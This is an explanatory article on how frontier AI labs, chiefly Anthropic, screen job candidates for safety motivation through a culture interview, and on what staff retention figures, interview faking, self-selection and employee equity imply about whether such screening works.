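# Screening for safety motivation in frontier AI lab hiring, and its critics

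## How do frontier AI labs screen for safety motivation?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI models. They all hire for technical skill, and some say they also hire for safety motivation, meaning a willingness to give something up to reduce the harm AI could do. The labs usually say "mission alignment" instead, which means that an employee's values agree with the company's stated purpose. That is a weaker condition, because a person can agree with a mission statement without having given anything up for it.

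Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most explicit about screening for safety motivation. Nearly every candidate there has to pass a non-technical "culture interview" about their values, ethical choices and view of AI risk. The company's leaders see this as one way to keep its purpose as it grows quickly. Critics doubt that interviewers can distinguish candidates who are committed to safety from those who only agree with it, or that a committed workforce changes what a lab does.

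### Why a lab would care about motives

Staff at a frontier lab make many safety decisions that nobody outside can check. A researcher who gets one worrying test result out of fifty has to decide whether to investigate it or dismiss it as noise, and outsiders see only the finished model and whatever the company chooses to publish. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable. But people inside the company judge how capable a model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, and they can rewrite the policy. They did so in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training past a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*.

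The need to decide quickly makes this worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he worried some critical decision would be made from a half-page memo, with two minutes to decide before lunch. He also said that at 2,500 people it had become very difficult to get involved in every detail. He offered neither remark as a defense of the culture interview, but together they make a decent argument for it, because when there is no time to consult a rule or a superior, much depends on the existing inclinations of the person deciding.

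Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, several former employees told Nolan (2026) that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also played a part. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that this alone would not give them values, so a lab also needed to work on alignment or safety. In both accounts, the founders left colleagues who had similar skills but different priorities.

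Anthropic probably needed little screening at first. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to work out how their money and careers can help others most. This is self-selection, in which people sort themselves by choosing to apply, decline or leave. It works less well for a large, rich employer, because the jobs attract people with every sort of motive. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), a Turkish news report. When it went public that November, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offering price, according to Fore's *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*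 (2026).

### Anthropic's process, step by step

Anthropic's questions about motive begin with the application form, which in 2025 asked applicants to answer "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words without help from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the company told applicants it wanted to evaluate their own communication skills. The answer therefore also served as a writing sample.

Anthropic candidates who get further go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, a summary of Jo Constantz's 28 May 2026 article in Bloomberg Businessweek. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells technical candidates to expect live coding, during which they may look things up, and a discussion of what motivates them. It tells other candidates to expect a conversation about how they think through problems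 and what draws them to the work. The company is relaxed about credentials, and about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, while some employees never went to college.

Anthropic does not mention the culture interview by name on that page, so most of the detail comes from reporters and people who have been through one. Constantz reported that the interview applies to nearly every role, from researcher to payroll, and that the interviewer may come from any department. Axios reported in *Scoop* (24 August 2026) that all candidates take the interview and that the interviewer is an employee nominated for the task. A payroll specialist may therefore face an engineer, which makes sense only if the interview is about the person rather than the job.

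According to The Decoder, failing the culture interview all but ends an application, apparently even for a candidate who did brilliantly in the coding round. A speaker on Bloomberg television, in a segment about the Businessweek article, said that the equivalent interview at many companies is "kind of a vibe check" that serves mainly to catch people who seem odd. The speaker said that Anthropic wants candidates to be odd in many ways and to push back, but that it also has a very definite sense of its own culture and looks for people who fit it.

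Axios reported that candidates who receive an offer cannot negotiate it. Anthropic gives rejected candidates no feedback on their interviews and invites them to apply again after twelve months, or sooner if their experience or skills have changed materially. The lack of feedback limits what outsiders can learn from these candidates, who can describe the questions and the interviewer's reactions but usually cannot know which round they failed.

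### What the interviewers ask

Reporters have described three questions in some detail. Interviewers ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it, and about an unusual belief they have defended in an uncomfortable setting. They also ask how candidates would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result.

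The questions about a quandary and an unusual belief both concern things the candidate has already done, and neither answer has to involve AI. The belief question seems meant to find people who are willing to disagree openly with others, which fits The Decoder's remark that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about Anthropic itself. The stock question is the most direct test of safety motivation because it is the only one of the three that involves a specific financial loss, but a candidate can give a good answer without losing any money.

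Accounts of Anthropic's "stock question" differ more than the headlines suggest. One anonymous applicant described to Axios the version in which the stock goes to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee attributed the difference to Anthropic suggesting questions to its interviewers without fully scripting them. The question therefore probably varies between interviews, and two candidates may have faced quite different tests.

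One account of a failed answer has circulated widely. A writer on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, recalled being "honest" and telling the interviewer that a fall to zero would not be a happy event. The writer wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a business that lasts, and added that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer." The next day, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported the story from Axios and quoted the same candidate, so the two articles amount to one piece of evidence. That evidence is thin, because the post gives the candidate's impression of the interviewer, not a score. The question is also ambiguous, since a candidate could hate losing the money and still support the decision, and someone who says so may be more truthful than someone who professes calm.

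Anthropic's leadership has at least discussed the scenario in public. In a blog post at the end of November 2026, which Fore quoted, Amodei called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that it is possible to build AI safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". An employee who could not accept that outcome would be a problem if Anthropic did stop, and the interviewer is in effect asking whether the candidate could accept it.

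Anthropic's culture interview may date from 2021 and its stock question from 2025 or a little earlier. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, said in a Bain Capital video from about 2024 that the company had had a culture interview "since day one". Two former employees told Axios that the interview did not previously include the stock question. If they are right, the company has not always tested candidates' willingness to lose their shares. Posts on Blind place the question in 2025, well before the Axios report and before the share sale, though the script is loose and some interviewers could have started asking it before others. The timing fits a response to the shares' growing value. Axios tied the question to Dario Amodei's doubts about why newer employees were joining, but nobody at Anthropic has confirmed that link on the record.

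### Anthropic's case for the interview

Daniela Amodei says that Anthropic is not looking for any particular belief. This is in some tension with its published values, under which the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions" and gives staff a shared purpose instead of competing goals. A candidate who thinks the mission should sometimes give way to other goals is unlikely to do well. The most charitable reading is that the company distinguishes priorities from predictions. Two people can disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, or whether Anthropic's strategy will prevent one, and both still put preventing it ahead of their pay. Anthropic leaves room for such disagreement by asking staff, under the heading "Hold light and shade", to keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in view.

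Dario Amodei's argument is mostly about trust between colleagues. In the conversation with Patel, he estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his working time on making sure the culture is good. He said this gives him leverage, because an executive at a company of that size cannot supervise the training of every model but can try to make sure that people work together and believe that everyone else is there "for the right reason". Every two weeks he talks to the whole company for an hour from a three- or four-page document and takes questions. He says these talks can be "entirely unfiltered" because "we try to hire people that we trust". On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he said the seven co-founders play a similar role by carrying the company's values and projecting them to a wider group, which lets the company grow without losing its unity.

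So the screen supports candor inside the company as well as care about risk. This helps because a chief executive who expects leaks will tell staff less, and staff who know less are less able to object. Companies outside AI might want the same benefit.

Anthropic's leaders describe the same mixture when they discuss whom they want to hire. In November 2026, days before the share sale, Dario Amodei discussed hiring with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. By then the share of time spent on talent and culture had risen to 40 to 50 percent, Gazete Oksijen reported, citing Business Insider. Amodei described four types of people whom the company avoids even when they are highly skilled, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people he refuses* (2026). The people it wants have low egos, work well in teams and care about the public benefit, according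 to Gazete Oksijen. Boris Cherny, who heads the coding product Claude Code, also wants humble colleagues. "Ego just gets in the way of stuff," he told Burleigh in *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (2026). Daniela Amodei told ABC News that she wants good communicators who are kind, compassionate and curious and want to help other people, as quoted in Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*.

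Most of these traits describe a pleasant colleague. Only the concern for public benefit, and perhaps the wish to help others, comes close to safety motivation, and a modest, cooperative person could lack both. The November remarks were also part of a pitch to investors. Dimon's bank was a lead underwriter of the share sale, and Amodei also told the audience "We're very paranoid" about AI safety and promoted a "no jerks" culture, according to Digital Journal's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026). The remarks are therefore good evidence of how Anthropic wants investors to see its hiring, but weaker evidence of how its interviewers assess candidates.

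### Other labs

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has described a similar practice. Daniel Gross, then its chief executive, told Reuters in September 2024 that the company spent hours checking whether candidates had "good character". This was practical because the company was very small and the founders could meet everyone. Good character is broader than safety motivation, and a candidate can have it regardless of what they think AI might do.

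A fair comparison with OpenAI and Google DeepMind would need to cover what their interviewers ask about motives and, more importantly, whether a bad answer can disqualify a strong engineer. Many employers ask applicants why they want the job, but Anthropic's interview stands out because it can reportedly disqualify people who have passed everything else. It is unclear whether either rival's interviews can do the same. Amodei told Patel that some other AI companies, which he declined to name, have suffered from infighting as they grew, but a competitor's chief executive is not the best source on that.

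Anthropic tries to influence its rivals' behavior through the people it hires. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. According to Fore, Amodei said at a 2024 conference that a rival that has heard the same reason five times "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. This account depends on Amodei's word. The tactic also requires candidates who hold offers from several labs and choose between them partly on safety, which is the kind of candidate the culture interview is meant to find.

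## What does Anthropic's higher staff retention show?

Anthropic keeps more of its staff than its main rivals do, and Dario Amodei credits the mission. When Meta offered enormous pay packages to hire AI researchers away from other companies in 2025, he said it was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the mission. Jackson (2025) quoted the remark next to the retention figures in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, and the two are often cited together. The figures suggest that Anthropic is good at keeping people, but they are much weaker evidence about why people stay. The best-known figure describes a small group who joined before the company was large or rich.

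### The 80% figure

The number comes from a talent report published on 20 May 2025 by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data (SignalFire, 2025). Two-year retention, the share of hires still at the company two years after joining, was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. That is a loss of about 11% a year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI.

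SignalFire took these rates from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves, and it warns of errors and incomplete dates. Anyone who leaves without updating their profile still looks like an employee. Jackson named two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but whose public profiles did not yet show it. The Meta figure also covers the whole company, because Meta's AI group has no separate LinkedIn page. It includes sales staff and recruiters, and presumably many of the people Meta laid off in 2022 and 2023.

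The 80% retention rate covers employees who joined at least two years earlier, and Jackson dates their hiring to between 2021 and early 2023. Reporters have sometimes misread this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described it as the rate for employees "hired over the last two years", but someone who joined six months ago could not yet have stayed for two years.

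This matters a lot because at least 4,360 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, too recently to have a two-year record. The early group also probably joined before Anthropic added the stock question to its culture interview, so the 80% can't show whether that question works.

### How much the gaps mean

SignalFire does not give the size of the early group. If it were 150 people, for example, a retention rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 0.064). If the same people with the same inclinations repeated the two years, chance alone might produce a rate anywhere from 74% to 86%.

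DeepMind's 78% falls well inside that range. In a group of 150, its two-point gap with Anthropic is three people, which could be chance. OpenAI's 67% falls well outside the range, and its 13-point gap is about 20 people, which is hard to attribute to chance. The conclusion about DeepMind doesn't depend much on the assumed group size of 150. The margin of error would shrink to two points only if the group exceeded 1,500 people, and Anthropic did not employ that many even at the end of 2024.

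Anthropic and DeepMind had about the same retention, and both did better than OpenAI. This counts against the idea that the culture interview explains Anthropic's retention, because nobody has reported a comparable interview at DeepMind. According to Nolan, however, DeepMind reportedly bound some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they were paid but could not join a rival. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million, plus equity, to stop staff leaving for Safe Superintelligence. Both practices would tend to raise the rivals' retention rates, so Anthropic's real advantage may be somewhat larger than it looks.

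### Moves between the labs

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These are the most striking figures in the report, and they are probably also the easiest to overinterpret.

Suppose one lab has 4,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and every engineer at either lab has a 2% chance of moving to the other each year. Then 80 people move from the large lab to the small one and 20 move back, a 4-to-1 flow even though no engineer prefers either employer. If SignalFire simply counted moves, an 8-to-1 flow between labs of these sizes would mean that engineers at the large lab were twice as likely to switch as those at the small one, which is a real preference but a much milder one than the 8-to-1 ratio implies.

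SignalFire does not state whether its ratios adjust for company size. Its phrase "more likely" suggests that they do, but "ratio" suggests a plain count. It also gives no counts, so 8 to 1 could mean 80 people against 10 or 16 against 2. The firm says some of the flow is to be expected when a fashionable startup hires from a larger lab with many long-serving staff.

Safety was the reason for some of these moves. Jan Leike, a prominent AI researcher, went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and complained that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. But LinkedIn profiles don't show why people changed jobs, and one well-known case is weak evidence of why the others moved.

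### Newer numbers, and what growth does to them

SignalFire was still using the 80% retention figure in January 2026, in advice to startups that also gave Anthropic's offer acceptance rate as 95%. More recent data mostly measure how many people a company hires for each one who leaves, rather than retention.

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (August 2025) grouped Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies adding engineers two to three times faster than they lost them. It excluded the newer AI labs from its analysis of long-term tenure because they had too little history. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted the same limitation for Anthropic and OpenAI and ranked Meta first, which had hired two engineers for each one it lost. Three months earlier, Meta had ranked last of the four companies compared on two-year retention.

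Zeki Data, a British company, has since produced a much more favorable figure for Anthropic by tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

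The ratio of hires to departures rises with growth even if nobody becomes less likely to quit. Suppose a lab starts the year with 1,000 engineers and loses 100 of them. If it only replaces those who left, it hires 100 people and its ratio is 1 to 1. If it doubles in size, it hires 1,100 and its ratio is 11 to 1, although each engineer still had a 10% chance of leaving. The ratio equals the growth rate divided by the loss rate, plus one.

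Zeki also estimated how fast each lab's research and engineering staff has grown since 2022, so we can calculate what the ratios would be if every lab lost 10% of its people a year.

| Lab | Yearly growth since 2022 | Hires per departure if 10% left each year | Hires per departure, Zeki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 152% | 16 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 97% | 11 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 4 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

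Growth alone would put the labs in the same order, but it doesn't account for all of Anthropic's lead. Running the formula backwards gives a yearly staff loss of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI, a bigger difference than SignalFire found. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios cover only 2025. New hires also rarely quit in their first few months, which makes retention look better at whichever lab is growing fastest.

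A larger worry is that SignalFire and Zeki disagree so much about Anthropic. Their ratios for Meta are close, at 2 and 3, but for Anthropic SignalFire reports "two to three times" and Zeki reports 22, which is at least seven times as high. The firms counted different jobs over different periods, which might explain some of the gap, but it is too wide to put much trust in either number as a precise measurement. Anthropic's own records would be better. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) takes headcount and employee equity from the company's prospectus but gives no attrition rate.

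Rapid growth can also make a company's retention look worse than it is. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Hiring alone could explain that figure. Anthropic grew from 940 people to 5,300 in 21 months, doubling roughly every eight and a half months, so half the staff would be about that new even if nobody had ever left. With so many recent hires, little can be known yet about whether the current workforce will stay.

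### Other reasons to stay

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's retention to autonomy for researchers, open intellectual debate, flexible work and career paths that don't force people into management. It also thought that engineers like to work on products they use, and many of them use Claude. It did not cite the culture interview. SignalFire's explanation, like Amodei's, is a guess about the motives behind career data.

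Prestige and momentum probably matter too. Researchers want to work with strong colleagues on the best models, and a growing company keeps creating senior jobs. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had been leaving because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan did not list safety among the reasons. Of the people who left DeepMind over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, where few people go out of concern for AI safety.

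Money may also help explain why staff stay. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. According to Cameron, employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus other equity awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the staff's combined wealth at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, but the split is very uneven. Cameron cited an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, so the typical employee probably has far less than $44 million. Fore reported in December that an estimated 598 employees other than the founders hold more than $100 million.

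The employees counted in the 80% figure had finished their two years by about early 2025, long before the share sale, so at most they were staying for wealth they hoped to have. Money is a much stronger explanation for low turnover in 2026. Anthropic was worth $965 billion that June, according to *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026), and $1.5 trillion at the offering price five months later. Anyone with unvested shares, which they would lose by leaving, had a strong reason to stay, whatever they thought about AI risk. Staff could sell only 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 results, so few had yet had much chance to sell and leave.

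For some early employees, the financial and moral reasons for staying may be hard to separate. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking him around late 2022 whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had. Someone who made that pledge might stay for the shares in order to give them away. They would also keep a third, or about $33 million of a $100 million stake.

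### The Meta offers

Turning down much more money to stay is a better test of motive than retention, because retention figures include people who had no better offer. Someone who refuses a large offer has at least nominally given something up.

Meta ran something like this experiment in the summer of 2025, when it tried to hire Anthropic's employees and some pay packages in the industry reportedly passed a billion dollars. Amodei did not match Meta's offers. He said that doing so would break Anthropic's principles of fairness, and that a person should not earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg's dart hit their name. By his account, several employees still turned Meta down, and some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Jackson could name only two engineers who had reportedly left for Meta.

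This is probably the best evidence in the retention debate, because Anthropic kept these people without outbidding Meta. It still has serious weaknesses. The account of the refusals comes from Amodei, who did not say how many people Meta approached or what it offered them. Sam Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, though he admitted that a few great ones had left. If that is true, top researchers also refused Meta at a lab with no known equivalent of Anthropic's screen.

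It is also unclear how much people gave up by refusing offers once their equity is counted. For example, an engineer in mid-2025 might have had $10 million in unvested Anthropic shares and a $40 million offer from Meta. Staying would cost the engineer $30 million at the current share price, but an engineer who expected the shares to more than quadruple would expect to make more by staying. By November 2026, many people who had made that bet were very rich. They could not have known this in 2025, and most people would prefer a guaranteed $40 million to a gamble with the same average payoff, so some refusals surely took conviction. That conviction might have been about safety or about whether Claude would beat its competitors.

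Someone who resigns over safety and leaves unvested shares behind has paid a much clearer price, and every such resignation lowers the retention rate.

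## Does the screen find committed people, or people who agree?

The culture interview has to rely on what candidates say, because an interviewer can't make them give up unvested shares to prove their commitment. People with little safety motivation can learn to give good answers, and the high pay gives them a strong reason to. Interviewers can also mistake agreement with Anthropic's views for commitment to safety, even when candidates answer honestly.

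### Can interviewers tell the difference?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks Anthropic does "a decent job" of screening. Dario Amodei may be less sure, since Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that he has expressed concern that new staff are coming for the money rather than the mission. That article relies on one unnamed source, and the later Axios article on the stock question cites an unnamed source who may be the same person. If the reports are right, his concern casts doubt on the screen, because nearly all of those new employees passed the culture interview.

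Candidates have good reason to prepare. Salaries reach $850,000 before equity, and successful clients of one coaching firm spend an average of $4,600 on coaching from current OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who work anonymously, according to The Decoder. The typical applicant probably spends much less. Aline Lerner, founder of the interview preparation company Interviewing.io, said it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars if your salary then goes up by $200,000, as Fore reported. With a raise of that size, $4,600 of coaching would pay for itself within a year, on average, if it raised the chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points.

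Much of this coaching is probably for the technical rounds, since Axios mentions mock interviews with engineers. But a coach who works at Anthropic has almost certainly passed the culture interview, and may also have given it to candidates.

Most people fake a little in job interviews even without a coach. Of 85 undergraduates who filled in a questionnaire after a real interview, 95% admitted to adjusting their opinions at least a little to suit the interviewer or the organization. Those who made up more of their answers were more likely to get a job offer or another interview.

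In mock interviews with 151 students, questions about what they would do in a hypothetical situation led to more faking than questions about what they had done. Follow-up questions led to more faking still, apparently because students took them as hints about what the interviewer wanted to hear. The differences were modest, though, and outright fabrication was about equally common with both types of question. The stock question is hypothetical, so it should be somewhat easier to fake than the questions about a moral quandary and an unusual belief.

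Personnel research offers more support for interviews in general. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that common hiring methods are useful but predict less than researchers had thought. Structured interviews, in which all candidates get the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way, ranked first. Anthropic uses a loose script, so it may not get the full benefit of this structure. More importantly, this research is mostly about predicting job performance. Nobody has published a test of whether an interview can predict who would give up a fortune to prevent a disaster.

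The closest research is on "person–organization fit", or how well someone's values match their employer's. In *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, Arthur, Bell and colleagues combined earlier results and estimated that fit has a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.24 with turnover, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The turnover correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation in who leaves (0.24² ≈ 0.06), so hiring for fit could explain a little of Anthropic's high retention, but probably not much.

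*Job-Fit Measures*, from the US Office of Personnel Management, cautions that research on using fit to reject applicants is "still in its infancy". Employers more often use these measures early on, to help applicants decide whether to withdraw. The culture interview may now have some of the same effect, because anyone who reads about the stock question and finds it ridiculous can apply elsewhere.

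### Why the applicants matter as much as the interviewers

Anthropic has not published how often its interviewers are right, but an invented example shows how much the result depends on who applies. Suppose 1,000 people reach the culture interview and 20% of them are committed to safety. If 70% of the committed people and 20% of the others pass, 300 people pass and 47% of them are committed. The table shows what happens if coaching doubles the others' pass rate, and then if committed people also become rarer among applicants.

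| Applicants | Committed people who pass | Others who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% committed, no coaching | 140 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 47% |
| 20% committed, others coached | 140 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 30% |
| 10% committed, others coached | 70 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 16% |

The interview helps in every row, because the committed share is higher among those who pass than among those who apply. But in the last row, about five in six of those who pass are not committed. The interviewers are as good as in the row above, and only the applicants have changed. A similar change in applicants as Anthropic has grown richer could have caused Amodei's reported worry, even if the culture interview works as well as it ever did.

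The interview also rejects some committed applicants, 60 of the 200 in the first row. The Blind writer who admitted that a stock crash would be unwelcome could be one of them, and a coached candidate would have known not to say it.

### The people who never apply

Even if all applicants are honest, they could give a lab a distorted view of the risk. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a November 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, explains how. It first notes that a company's owners lose everything whether the company goes bankrupt or the world ends, so the two are equally bad for them financially.

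Suppose a company can either take a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no effect otherwise, or accept a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, the first choice has an expected cost of 10% of that value and the second costs 20%. A company that cared only about money would therefore choose the first, though its employees presumably would not if they knew the odds.

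But employees don't know the odds, and their estimates differ. If the company hires only people who think the risk is low enough to accept, its staff will sincerely believe the gamble is a good idea, and they will be wrong. This can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe, and without the hiring department planning it.

To see how this might work with a culture interview, imagine five equally skilled researchers who put the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. Their average is 10%, which happens to be correct. The interviewer rejects the researcher who said 2% for not taking the danger seriously. Those who said 15% and 18% won't work for a company that builds something so dangerous. The lab hires the remaining two, whose average is 7.5%. Their estimates are only 5 points apart, compared with 16 for the original five, so they may take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

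In this example, however, the interview makes the lab's view more accurate. Without it, the lab would also hire the researcher who said 2%, and the average would fall to 5.7%. The distortion comes from the people who refuse to join, and interviewers can't correct for it because those people never turn up.

An OpenAI researcher who writes as leogao made a similar point in the comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. The researcher called selective hiring "very real" and attributed much of it to the candidates themselves, saying that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. The researcher also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't see extinction from advanced AI as a serious possibility.

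This is one insider's impression of a different company, but it suggests that a lab without a strict screen may fill up with people who rarely think about the question, rather than with a healthy mix of opinions. For most people a job is just a job, as leogao pointed out, and insisting on shared beliefs makes hiring much harder.

One weakness of the five-researcher example is that worried people do join Anthropic. Amodei wrote in a 2022 memo that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance of advanced AI destroying or permanently stunting humanity, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). He would have refused to join the lab in the example.

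People like Amodei build AI because they think the danger would be greater if they left it to others. So the belief that matters most may be about what would happen if Anthropic stayed out. For example, two researchers might put the risk at 25% with Anthropic building AI. One thinks it would be 27% without Anthropic, and takes the job. The other thinks it would be 23%, because there would be less competition, and stays away. Both are very worried and might accept a large pay cut for safety, but only the first takes part in Anthropic's discussions of its strategy.

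One commenter on the LessWrong essay thought this reasoning could be sound, since a safety-minded lab can lobby for better laws and take cheap precautions that a replacement wouldn't bother with. But the commenter found it worrying that people at so many labs believe this about their own employer, since they can't all be right.

### Agreement inside the company

The Washington Post's article, *Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future*, describes Anthropic's staff as sharing much more than a concern for safety. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's culture, including several current and former employees. According to the passages on Slashdot, staff treat it as obvious that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. A former employee who left in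 2026 summarized the prevailing attitude to power as "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power".

The article also quotes a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Critics like to quote this message, but it is ambiguous. The manager was probably joking, and members of actual cults don't usually call them cults. Still, the joke works only if people at Anthropic recognize that the interview tests for belief.

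Constantz's Businessweek feature describes a more troubling case, in which a candidate talked about near-term concerns over AI that seemed too shallow to the interviewer. Perhaps the candidate hadn't thought about them carefully, which would be a fair reason for a low score. But someone can care deeply about the damage AI could do next year and doubt that it will ever threaten humanity. If the problem was that the candidate worried about the wrong harms, the interviewer was testing for agreement with Anthropic's picture of the future, and Daniela Amodei's statement that Anthropic isn't looking for any particular belief would be hard to defend.

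Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company seeking obedience would hardly expect candidates to think critically about the company itself. Shared purpose can also make disagreement easier. If I trust that you want AI to be safe, you can tell me my plan is dangerous without my suspecting you of playing politics.

Amodei's openness with his staff may help here, although it mostly shows that he shares information with employees, who might not be equally frank with him. Fortune noted that the investor Ray Dalio has also promoted very blunt communication at work, and that critics think this bluntness can make employees more closed off.

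It is less clear whether Anthropic also welcomes doubt that the company should exist. Reporters have not described a candidate who expressed that doubt and passed. The stock question comes close to testing for it, but in its scenario the company has already decided to stop, and the candidate only has to accept the decision. An employee who concludes that Anthropic should stop while its leaders want to continue is in a much harder position, and a good answer to the stock question is weak evidence of what that employee would do.

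### Persuasion and money

Conformity, a narrowing of the views that people in a group hold or voice, can develop after people join a lab as well as through hiring. Colleagues may persuade them, which is good if the arguments are sound. Owning shares in the lab may also make some conclusions more comfortable than others.

Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, describes a lunch where someone remarked that everybody was there because they worried about existential risk. A colleague answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. Even when the office had about forty people, not everyone shared the official motive, and they could say so, although nobody seemed keen to discuss it.

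Vendrov came to doubt the company's approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He found its leaders "very responsive to criticism" and his colleagues brilliant, and he kept losing the arguments. He suppressed his doubts and decided he needed better evidence. He stresses that this is one junior employee's memory of a few months. He may have been wrong about the research, but losing the arguments is weak evidence of that, because a person outnumbered by clever colleagues will lose many arguments whether or not he is right.

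Persuasion and selection can also reinforce each other. If the people most skeptical of Anthropic never joined, a new employee will mostly hear arguments from colleagues who found the case for joining convincing. Even an employee who is indifferent to money could absorb a biased view from them.

Rapid growth works against a unified culture. OpenAI roughly doubled in size every year, according to leogao, and new arrivals from Google and Amazon formed their own "little googletowns and amazontowns" inside it. Anthropic has been doubling even faster. The unified culture that the Washington Post describes may already be more typical of earlier staff than of the thousands who joined after 2024. If so, there is less conformity, but also less of the commitment that the screen is supposed to protect.

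Money affects both groups. An employee with $20 million in shares would lose $2 million if a delayed model release cut the share price by 10%. That is a conflict of interest for anyone who helps decide whether a model is safe to release. Pledging the shares to charity reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because people who plan to give money away usually want to have more to give.

Some Anthropic employees have discussed this openly. One who works on the document that sets out Claude's values acknowledged the conflict and decided to accept the equity for now, partly to donate and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family, but left open giving it up later. Another argued that friends, colleagues and a stable, prestigious job distort people's judgment far more than shares do, and couldn't recall thinking about equity when arguing internally for choices that would cost the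 company money. Critics replied that people don't notice most of their own biases. They are right, but this doesn't show that equity distorts judgment more than friendships do.

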